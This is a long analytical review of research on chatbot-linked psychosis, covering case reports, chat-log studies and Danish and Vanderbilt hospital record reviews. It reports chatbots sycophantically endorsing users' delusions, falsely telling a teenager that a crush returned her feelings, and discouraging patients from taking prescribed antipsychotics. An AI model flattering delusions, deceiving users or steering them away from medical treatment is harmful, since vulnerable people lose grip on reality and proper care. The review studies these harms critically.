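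The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the starting point, and few people are 50% confident that they can bend time. Someone who gave the idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%. In this model, that person would almost never bring the idea up, so the loop would rarely start. The model explains how a serious suspicion can become a conviction, but not where the suspicion came from. It also describes overconfidence better than psychosis, because its users would change their minds if they received enough good evidence, whereas a delusion persists despite such evidence.

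The same limit applies to *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which models the process with differential equations and concludes that strong, authentic evidence can return a user to a true belief.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe an experiment that shows something similar in real people. They asked 557 volunteers to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with help from a chatbot that supplied more examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident without learning anything, while 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong.

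Among participants who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its normal behavior, 5.9% found the puzzle's rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. So a chatbot can make ordinary people more confident in a wrong idea within minutes. But the participants had little reason to care about the puzzle, and none became delusional.

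### The loop in real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for a feedback loop in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then tested whether a delusional message from one side made later delusional messages more likely.

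A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the conversations much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had an effect on users that was weaker at first but lasted longer.

The strongest influence over time was the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence corresponded to roughly triple the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while each of the other influences raised the odds by less than 50%. This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has affirmed a delusion, its tendency to stay consistent can keep the delusion going even if the user adds nothing new. If so, starting a new conversation with memory off should weaken this effect, which researchers could test.

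These results do not establish whether the chatbots made anyone ill. The method shows that one kind of message tends to precede another, but a hidden cause could produce the same pattern. For example, a user who has not slept may send delusional messages for hours, and the chatbot's replies would then appear to predict messages that sleeplessness had caused. All 19 people had given their conversations to a study of chatbot harm, most through a support group, so the results may not apply to users who were not harmed.

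### Older delusions about technology

The psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) that there is little new about chatbot-linked psychosis, because people have long had delusions about books, films, radio and television. On this view, a chatbot may supply the subject of a delusion without causing it.

They also give the main reply to their own objection: "Books and films do not converse." A newsreader cannot hear a viewer's theory, let alone improve it, but a chatbot can respond to a user's theory within seconds. Augustin and colleagues call this "hyperpersonalized generation" because the chatbot produces new material to fit the user's ideas and history.

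The kind of technology may also affect the kind of delusion. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, the algorithms that select social media posts lend themselves to beliefs about surveillance, because their selections can feel like the work of someone watching. Chatbots reply in natural language, which encourages users to believe that a mind with intentions is behind the words.

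The objection works well for delusions that are merely about a chatbot, such as the belief that it is spying on the user. It works less well when the chat log shows an idea growing more elaborate with each reply, since television could not have done that. The Vanderbilt researchers tried to sort their patients by the role the chatbot had played. The difference from television shows what a chatbot could do, but not how often it makes someone ill.

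### The dispute over the name

Preda calls the condition "AI-induced psychosis" and has described it as a new and complex clinical syndrome. Sarma rejects even "AI psychosis" because, as he told UCSF Magazine, it implies a direct cause. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* uses the word "induced" but states that it makes no claim about cause. This is confusing, because doctors use "drug-induced psychosis" to mean that the drug caused it.

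That review also shows that the label can cover several kinds of cases. Some patients may have a psychotic illness in which AI is only the subject of their delusions. Others may have been vulnerable to psychosis and developed it because of stress connected with AI. Others may have strongly held ideas that fall short of psychosis, or mania or depression with delusions that happen to involve AI. Press accounts rarely contain enough detail to tell these groups apart.

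James MacCabe's alternative term, "AI delusional disorder", may fit the people who told their stories to reporters better than Sakata's hospitalized patients, some of whom had symptoms besides delusions.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that there is a new disorder to name, so a different name would not resolve their objection. They criticize a published definition for covering any psychiatric symptom that worsens after intense chatbot use. Someone with an anxiety disorder who sleeps badly after a long conversation would meet it without having lost touch with reality. They accept that chatbots may do harm, and suggest that a user can drift into a private world but still feel that other people share it because the chatbot agrees.

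Nielsen and Osler's main objection is that the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness behind it. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbors are spying on them, but may need different treatment. Patients who believe that ChatGPT is conscious may likewise have different illnesses and need different treatment.

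## Published case reports

A case report sets out one patient's history, examination, treatment and outcome, so readers can look for other causes of the illness. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), the UCSF report that the Journal cited, describes a 26-year-old woman identified as Ms. A. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function, but she had never used a chatbot. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had never been psychotic or manic. The only illnesses recorded in her family were an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, neither of which is psychotic.

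### Ms. A's first episode

Ms. A started using GPT-4o after being on call left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before. In between mundane questions, she asked the chatbot if he had left her an AI copy of himself, one she was "supposed to find". She stayed awake another night with the chatbot, gave it more details about him, and urged it to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" information.

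ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also produced a long list of "digital footprints" from his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

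Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized. She spoke fast, jumped between ideas, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She improved on the third, cariprazine, together with a sedative for sleep. After seven days she went home without delusions. Her doctors diagnosed "unspecified psychosis" and had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

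Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use and had "no precursor". If so, the chatbot did more than repeat an existing delusion. But Ms. A seems to have raised the possibility of a hidden AI brother herself, when she was already badly short of sleep. The words "supposed to find" also suggest that she already thought he had left something for her. The conversation is better evidence that ChatGPT developed the idea than that it started it. Pierre and colleagues concluded that chatbots had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike a television or radio that features in someone's delusions.

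OpenAI replied to the Journal that Ms. A had described herself as prone to "magical thinking", was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had gone long stretches without sleep before her hospital stays. The case report includes all of these risk factors, and Pierre and colleagues discuss most of them as possible confounders. This is a serious objection. The antidepressant is relevant, along with the stimulant and lost sleep, because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder.

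However, a vulnerable patient can still be harmed by something else, and one item on OpenAI's list, lack of sleep, is connected to the chatbot. Ms. A's job kept her awake the first night, but she spent the second night talking to ChatGPT. If that second night pushed her into psychosis, the chatbot may have contributed by keeping her awake, whatever it told her. It would help to know whether she had taken the same medicines and worked similar shifts for years without trouble. Pierre and colleagues report her doses but not how long she had been taking the medicines.

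### The relapse

After Ms. A went home, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, asked it for a form of therapy and talked to it at length about a budding relationship. Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to the hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days without persistent delusions.

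Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a side effect sometimes stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, then restart it to see whether the symptom returns. If both happen, that is fairly good evidence that the drug is the cause, even in a single patient. Ms. A's relapse resembles this test, but too many other things changed at the same time to show that the chatbot caused it.

| | Before the first admission | During the first admission | Before the relapse |
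|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | Heavy, with GPT-4o | Not reported | Heavy, with GPT-5 |
| Stimulant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Tapered | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |
| Sleep | Very little | Sedative as needed | Little |

The patient's use of a stimulant and an antidepressant coincided with her illness as closely as her chatbot use did. The lack of an antipsychotic could explain the relapse without either drug.

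The change of model makes sycophancy a less convincing explanation for the second episode. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot. But a delusion may need less encouragement to return than to form. The word "manipulate" and her request for "magical realism energy" both suggest that she had been steering GPT-4o toward the answers she wanted.

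Summaries of the case tend to omit these details. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, attribute the recurrence to continued AI use after she stopped her medication, and leave out the restarted stimulant and the lost sleep. Live Science reports that she "dove back into" long chatbot sessions amid another sleepless night, but does not mention the air travel.

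Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode in any one patient or amplified one that was already emerging. He recommended careful timelines, which would help establish the order of events but can't show what would have happened to Ms. A if she had spent the same two nights awake without ChatGPT. An episode would be harder to explain in other ways if the patient had slept normally, took no drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness, but the same uncertainty would remain.

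Single cases can sometimes establish a cause. Abesadze and colleagues include a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and hallucinated after he replaced table salt with sodium bromide because of misinformation from a chatbot. Bromide is a known poison that can cause psychosis, so each step between the chatbot's answer and the man's illness is well understood. When the suspected cause is a conversation, no similarly well-understood steps connect it to the illness. In a June 2026 review of the field, Augustin and colleagues found no reported case that had established that interaction with AI caused someone's delusions.

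### A man whose chatbot advised against his medicine

There is somewhat better evidence that chatbots can interfere with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. At a recreational event, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of the same drug, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it should be studied because of its connection with AI. He was also dealing with gambling debts, stress at work and the death of a parent a few years earlier.

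A physical examination and blood tests in the emergency department found nothing abnormal. His doctors did not scan his brain or record its electrical activity, because he had no neurological signs and the drugs were an obvious explanation.

The man gave Shah and Morrin the transcript of a conversation with GPT-4o that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". Mania does usually involve a loss of insight, but the doctors who examined him found that he recognized little wrong with himself beyond insomnia.

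The chatbot sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also offered branding suggestions for spreading his revelations, recommended supplements, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency doctors had prescribed. He declined the olanzapine and cited the chatbot's advice as a reason.

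This evidence is more specific than anything in Ms. A's case. The transcript contains the advice, his decision matches it, and he connected the two. It doesn't prove that the advice caused his refusal, since people with mania often refuse medicine. He refused olanzapine again several weeks later in a private hospital, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT.

Doctors had detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory admission for up to 28 days in England and Wales. He accepted olanzapine on the ward, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He then spent six weeks in the private hospital, where he was mildly manic at first but recovered fully even after stopping olanzapine. Shah and Morrin thought his earlier drug use was the more likely cause of his illness and called any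 contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't show that the ChatGPT ban worked, because he was also sleeping, receiving therapy and staying off psychedelics.

The patient wrote in the report that he had used AI reliably for years and had begun to treat it as a trustworthy source, and that he ignored his family, friends and doctors during the episode. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor or other health professional. The comparison is informative, but a single prompt cannot reproduce a conversation that lasted for days, and he might not have followed the better advice during the episode.

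### A patient who skipped doses

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose only earlier psychiatric problem was social anxiety. He believed that online media contained coded messages to guide him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Clinicians at a program for first-episode psychosis prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but after six weeks he had improved little. His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive and spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

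A peer-support worker who had gained the young man's trust provided the explanation. The young man was spending several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called "Noah", which he described as the only person who understood him. When he raised worries about his medicine, Noah repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

His illness had begun before this heavy chatbot use, so Noah is unlikely to have triggered it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas considered it likely that the chatbot kept him ill by turning him against his medicine, but noted that he might have skipped doses anyway, for example because he didn't think he was ill. They quoted no chat log and reported no physical findings or drug test that would help rule out other causes.

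With his agreement, the team replaced the tablets with long-acting injections, which he could not skip from day to day. They talked with him about the harm Noah's advice had done rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. He also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks, and join a support group for people with social anxiety. His delusions weakened over about three months, though Palaniyappan and Krishnadas do not report that the delusions disappeared. His stability closely followed how consistently he accepted the injections. This fits their view that missed medicine was the main problem, but he also used the chatbot less and had more human company during those months.

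### A 13-year-old with a fever

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot use preceded her psychosis. Her parents took her to an emergency department in Britain after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior. She had grandiose delusions, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

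After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it, "like a replacement friend".

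The link between those conversations and the voices of her ancestors bears more on the content of her psychosis than on its cause, since a girl already preoccupied with her ancestors might have heard them whatever had made her ill. She had also had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression, including suicidal thoughts, and mood disorder ran in her family. Other pupils had bullied her in the past, and she was under pressure at school. In the days before she reached the hospital, she probably had a viral infection and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

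Her fast heartbeat and low fever meant she might have a physical illness, because infections can cause confusion and hallucinations. Extensive tests found no underlying physical disease. She took olanzapine and, briefly, sedatives, and her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to the hospital, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

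That later course makes it less likely that the chatbot caused an illness she would never otherwise have had. The chatbot could still have brought on her first episode early, perhaps by reducing her sleep. Aquilina leaves this open, describing unregulated access to such tools as a risk, combined with other factors, for starting "and/or" prolonging serious mental illness.

### Larger collections

Some publications cover many cases in less detail. Abesadze and colleagues summarize a series by Altinisik and others of three autistic people who deteriorated after intensive chatbot use. One was a 30-year-old man with psychotic mania who needed three hospital stays. The other two were teenagers, whose problems included depression, self-harm and, in one case, suicide. The man's history resembles that of Jacob Irwin, whom the Journal profiled in July 2025. If he is Irwin, the series and the newspaper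 profile are not independent evidence, because they describe the same case.

Abesadze and colleagues misleadingly describe their review as an analysis of 35 clinical cases. The 35 entries in their table are publications, and only five of them describe a single patient. Others are commentaries, literature reviews, a test using three simulated patients, and a 2005 experiment on people's relationships with computers. One entry covers 36 cases from the press, so 35 can't be used as either a minimum or a maximum count of cases.

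*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is larger and more systematic. It draws on 185 written accounts of harm, some from the users themselves and some second-hand. Raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of them (55%). Because every account reported harm, that percentage doesn't show how often ordinary users become delusional. The accounts are more useful for finding which delusions and chatbot behaviors tend to appear together. They are less useful for studying timing, because only 86 gave the month and year the harm began.

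### What a chat log adds

People who have recovered from psychosis may remember little of it, or may reinterpret it after reading about similar cases. A chat log preserves the wording and order of the messages. Without one, Ms. A's doctors might have learned that ChatGPT encouraged her without learning that it had also warned her or that she had asked it for magical realism.

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) described a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis who called the police because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. He was using cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and sleeping very little. He declined psychiatric treatment and left the emergency department the next day. Caldwell and Ho thought AI had probably made his symptoms worse, mainly because he was giving up sleep to work with it. They did not examine his conversations,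 so nobody can tell whether a chatbot had endorsed his fears, challenged them or only answered questions about physics.

Logs have gaps too. Shah and Morrin saw no request for flattering replies in their patient's transcript, but he could have made one in a conversation they had no access to. Readers usually see only the excerpts that the doctors choose. Shah and Morrin fairly mention the chatbot's advice about sleep and work, but only in their text, and their table of dozens of its most extravagant or troubling replies leaves a much stronger impression.

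Even a complete chat log leaves out what happened offline, such as what drugs the person took or how long they slept. The UCSF psychiatrists therefore plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records in a study with Stanford University.

### Why striking cases reach print

Medical journals publish case reports largely because the cases are new or surprising. Pierre and colleagues described theirs as among the first of its kind, as did Shah and Morrin. Aquilina believed hers was the first. Caldwell and Ho knew of no earlier report of "AI psychosis" together with drug-induced psychosis. A doctor has much less reason to write about a psychotic patient who used a chatbot for recipes, or one who followed a chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

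Published chat logs prove that chatbots sometimes endorse users' delusions, but cannot show how often. If chatbots endorsed the delusions of one psychotic user in 50 and gave the other 49 harmless answers, but doctors wrote up only the one case, every published log would show a chatbot endorsing a delusion.

The same problem affects any pattern across the cases. GPT-4o was involved in Ms. A's first episode and in Shah and Morrin's case, and it was the main model for at least ten of the 19 people whose conversations Mehta and colleagues analyzed. As ChatGPT's standard model at the time, it would appear often in any collection of cases from that period, though it may well also have been unusually harmful. Some of the 19 people had also reached the researchers through media contacts, which favors stories that interest reporters. As late as August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) described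 current understanding as driven largely by press stories and individual case reports.

Selection also leaves some cases out of the published reports. Abesadze and colleagues point out that doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, and a patient may have deleted the log, as the 19-year-old did for good clinical reasons. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas learned about Noah only because their patient trusted a support worker enough to mention it. Otherwise, the patient's notes might have described him only as a young man whose medicine did not work.

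## Reviews of hospital records

A record review begins with everyone a hospital treated over some period, so it can pick up ordinary cases as well as the striking ones that reach medical journals. Researchers search the notes that staff have already written and count the patients who fit a pattern. They may not need to contact the patients. In Denmark, a regional legal office waived the consent requirement, so the researchers did not need volunteers, whereas studies of donated chat logs do. But the Danish researchers could find only what a doctor or nurse had written down.

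### From keyword to case

Researchers first search the records by computer for words such as "ChatGPT". Many matches are irrelevant. A nurse may have written that a patient's mother looked up a side effect on ChatGPT, and "AI" in a medical note can stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. The researchers discard these notes and exclude patients who fall outside the study, such as those without psychosis. Raters then read the remaining notes and apply written criteria to decide who counts as a case. If two raters work separately before comparing their answers, one person's hunches have less influence. Finally, the researchers sort the cases into categories and count patients rather than notes, because one hospital stay can produce dozens of notes.

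The total depends on how the records are searched and which cases are counted. A search for "ChatGPT" alone will miss a patient whose doctor wrote "talks to an AI all night", and loose criteria will include patients whom a chatbot never harmed. A Danish group and a group at Vanderbilt University Medical Center made different choices at nearly every step, so their totals measure different things.

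### The Danish review

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of the public psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The service treated 53,974 patients between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, and its staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them, or roughly 200 per patient. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". They had asked ChatGPT to suggest the misspellings.

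The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, discussed the doubtful ones, and agreed that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health.

Besides psychosis, the criteria for harm covered patients who used a chatbot for compulsive checking, for counting calories during an eating disorder, or to ask about suicide methods. The researchers labeled each patient by the main problem. Delusions were the most common, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Each of the other categories, which included mania and related states, depression, anxiety and obsessions, had fewer than five patients. The researchers withheld the exact numbers for these categories to keep patients from being identified.

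So at most 15 of the 38 had delusions or mania as their main problem. A few others may also have had delusions, since a suicidal patient with delusions could appear under suicidality. But the criteria included patients for whom a chatbot was only the subject of a delusion. A man convinced that ChatGPT was spying on him could have qualified even if he had barely used it. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual patients, so readers can't tell how many of the 11 were like this.

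The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems as they might in therapy, easing loneliness or getting an interpretation of their symptoms. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. The researchers cautioned that companies had generally not designed or tested chatbots for therapy or diagnosis. Companionship is also hard to classify as helpful or harmful from a brief note. The 19-year-old in the case report by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas would have said that his chatbot eased his loneliness, even though it was telling him to skip his medicine.

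The 38 patients were 30% of the 126 whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but this doesn't mean that chatbots harm 30% of the psychiatric patients who use them, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when it worries them. Most patients' chatbot use also went unrecorded. Only 0.23% of patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, although half of all the patients were 27 or younger. If one patient in ten had used one, there would have been about 5,400 users, and about 98% of them would have had no mention of it in their notes.

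Mentions became more frequent over the study period. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear increase in entries about potentially harmful use, but the published article describes a rise in notes containing any of the search terms, which would include harmless uses. Østergaard acknowledged in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that part of the increase was probably due to "greater awareness of the technology" among staff. News stories about chatbot-linked psychosis can explain little of the increase, because the study ended in June 2025, just as coverage was surging.

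He also said the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". The search certainly missed cases, but nobody knows how many. Some of the 38 might also be excluded if researchers could establish what the chatbot had done.

Based on the results, Østergaard told Aarhus University that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In the article, he and his colleagues were more cautious about cause. They wrote that the notes were by no means evidence of a causal effect, since nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. The two positions are compatible, because doctors often advise caution before anyone has proved harm. But if chatbots were really helping some of the 32 patients who used them constructively, such advice could deprive them of that help.

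### The Vanderbilt review

The Vanderbilt group, which included Zachary Bergson and the psychologist Julia Sheffield, looked only at patients with psychosis. Its study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026, covered 215,712 people who had received mental-health care since December 2022. Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, that these people had 578,058 records of care.

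The researchers searched for "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", so their search was broader than the Danish one. They excluded records unrelated to artificial intelligence and those in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Лищук (2026) reported in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, on the Russian science site N+1, that this left 187 visits or admissions by 73 patients. The patients were 17 to 81 years old, with a median age of 32, and about two-thirds were men.

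Three raters read the notes and divided the 73 patients into groups:

- 28 had chatbot-linked psychosis, meaning that the raters thought chatbot use had made their symptoms worse.
- 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way, for example to find recipes.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention any use of a chatbot.

An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports the same three totals as the published version but gives the end of the search as 1 April 2026 instead of 15 April. Either the extra two weeks produced no new patients or the researchers corrected the date, and neither would affect the results.

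Counting every psychotic patient who talked about AI would have doubled the total of chatbot-linked cases, because 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

### Four roles for a chatbot

The raters also judged the chatbot's role in each of the 28 chatbot-linked cases. They used four predefined categories that John Torous and his colleagues had proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* earlier that year.

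| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone who had been well | 3 | 11% |
| Amplifier | Made existing symptoms worse by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 | 64% |
| Co-author | Built up a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 | 0% |
| Object | Became the focus of the person's delusions | 6 | 21% |
| None of these | | 1 | 4% |

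Accounts of the study differ on how to classify one patient. Lee and *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (刘, 2026), a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, both list no co-authors and one patient who fitted no category. Лищук counts that patient as a co-author. The table follows Lee and 刘 because two of the percentages in Лищук's Russian article do not match its patient counts.

The chatbot was a co-author in at most one of the hospital's cases, which makes them look quite different from the best-known stories in the press, such as that of the man who spent three weeks developing a mathematical formula with ChatGPT. Torous had also listed co-author among the more common roles. The difference may come from the evidence, since a chat log can show a story growing over hundreds of messages, but a doctor's note may record only that the patient "believes ChatGPT confirmed his mission", which sounds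 like amplification. The raters might have classed some of the 18 amplifiers as co-authors if they had been able to read the conversations.

Torous illustrated the object role to the Harvard Gazette with the example of a person developing schizophrenia who begins to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He expected the illness to continue even if the person lost access to the chatbot. By that reasoning, the six patients in this category are the least likely of the 28 to have become ill because of a chatbot.

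The scheme has no category for heavy chatbot use as a symptom. If a manic patient stayed up all night talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything, a rater would probably call the chatbot an amplifier, even if the mania would have followed the same course without it. Some of the 18 amplifier cases may be like this.

### Patients in a first episode

The most distinctive finding was that patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were more often psychotic for the first time in their lives. This was true of 17 of the 28 (61%), compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%) and eight of the 28 patients with delusions about AI and no recorded use (29%). If the groups did not really differ, gaps this large would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time in the comparison with neutral users and 3% of the time in the other. The groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 61% is wide,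 from about 42% to 76%.

The raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three patients, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients already had symptoms, or a delusion about the chatbot, that the raters did not attribute to it.

Sheffield thinks people are especially vulnerable while psychosis is first developing. She told Psychiatric News that new psychotic experiences are confusing and that people going through them are "hungry for answers". Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may recognize a strange thought as part of the illness, or have a doctor who does, but someone who suddenly feels that strangers are sending signals has no such explanation and may ask ChatGPT for one. This account is plausible and fits the case of Ms. A, who asked a chatbot about her dead brother during what became her first episode.

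The result could also have more ordinary causes. Lee points out that doctors interview first-episode patients at length, and a longer interview is more likely to bring up chatbot use. Age may matter too, because first episodes and chatbot use are both more common among the young. The patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were significantly younger than those in the comparison groups, and half were 27 or younger. But the neutral users had all used chatbots too, so age cannot easily explain the gap with that group unless younger people use chatbots more intensively.

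The raters' expectations could also have contributed. When a patient with long-standing schizophrenia gets worse, the illness is an obvious explanation, but the chatbot stands out as a possible cause when a 25-year-old with no psychiatric history becomes psychotic after a week of talking to ChatGPT.

None of the percentages gives a first-episode patient's risk. To calculate that, researchers would need the total number of first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated. If doctors recorded chatbots as a problem equally often in first and later episodes, about 61% of all Vanderbilt's psychotic patients would have to be in a first episode. That seems unlikely for a large medical center, which also treats many people with long-standing illness. Doctors there therefore probably recorded chatbot-linked psychosis at a higher rate in first-episode patients. Whether it also occurred at a higher rate depends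 on whether they asked both groups about chatbots equally often.

Лищук reports no significant differences between patients with chatbot-linked psychosis and the comparison groups in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts, although the groups were small enough that moderate differences could have been missed. Patients with chatbot-linked psychosis more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, as Ms. A did. Doctors commonly use that diagnosis early on, before they can tell whether a patient has schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or something else, so it need not mean that these patients had an unusual kind of illness.

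### What 0.013% measures

The 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712, or about one in 7,700. Most news reports of the study led with this figure or with the word "rare". The psychiatrist Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the research, found the number of cases surprisingly low, according to Lee, and urged caution about the term "AI psychosis".

The 215,712 people were all of the hospital's mental-health patients, including those with anxiety, depression or attention problems, and those who had never used a chatbot. The rate would be much higher among people with psychosis. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic illness, which is only an illustrative figure, the same 28 people would be one in 385 of those with psychosis. If a third of that group used chatbots, the 28 would be one in 128 of those users.

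The figure also does not give the risk for the general public. Everyone in the study already had some reason to seek mental-health care, which would tend to make the rate higher than in the general population. The study omits people who became delusional but went to another hospital or never sought treatment. Vanderbilt may also have more cases than a typical hospital, because its clinicians began the search after noticing a rise in such patients.

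The 11 patients with delusions in the Danish study were 0.020% of its patients, or about one in 4,900. That is about one and a half times the Vanderbilt rate, even though the Danish study ended ten months earlier and used fewer search words. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Danish patients face a greater danger, because the Danish service provides specialized psychiatric care and its patients may be more seriously ill on average. The Danish researchers also needed only to find that harm was possible to count a case.

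Together, the 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of those treated, the same percentage as OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT users. The Danish percentage covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years, so the match does not confirm either figure.

### Cases before and after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of Vanderbilt's 28 chatbot-linked cases (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers noted that the timing coincided with that model's sycophantic behavior, Psychiatric News reports.

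The period after the release was also longer, at about 57% of the time the study covered, so if cases had arrived at a steady rate, 16 of the 28 would have fallen within it. Instead the rate rose from about one case every four months to one a month, an increase of about four and a half times.

Growth in chatbot use alone could account for that. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million two years later. Use among Vanderbilt's patients may have grown more slowly than use worldwide, but even a fourfold increase would leave little of the rise to attribute to a change in the model. Publicity in the second half of 2025 would also have led more doctors to ask patients about chatbots.

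Patients seen after GPT-4o's release may not have used GPT-4o. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that the search word "ChatGPT" matched the records of 15 of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis (53.6%). The others may have used different chatbots, or their doctors may have written only "AI". OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, eight months before the study ended.

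A better test would compare the number of cases per user while GPT-4o was the standard model with the rate after GPT-5 replaced it. If sycophancy caused the cases and GPT-5 was less sycophantic, the rate should fall. Twenty-eight patients are too few for this comparison, and the hospital would need to know which model each patient used.

### Questions that staff did not ask

Both studies included patients only if chatbots came up, a staff member chose to record it, and the note contained one of the search words. The Vanderbilt study also required a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. The Danish researchers said that staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, and warned against treating their count as a rate of harm.

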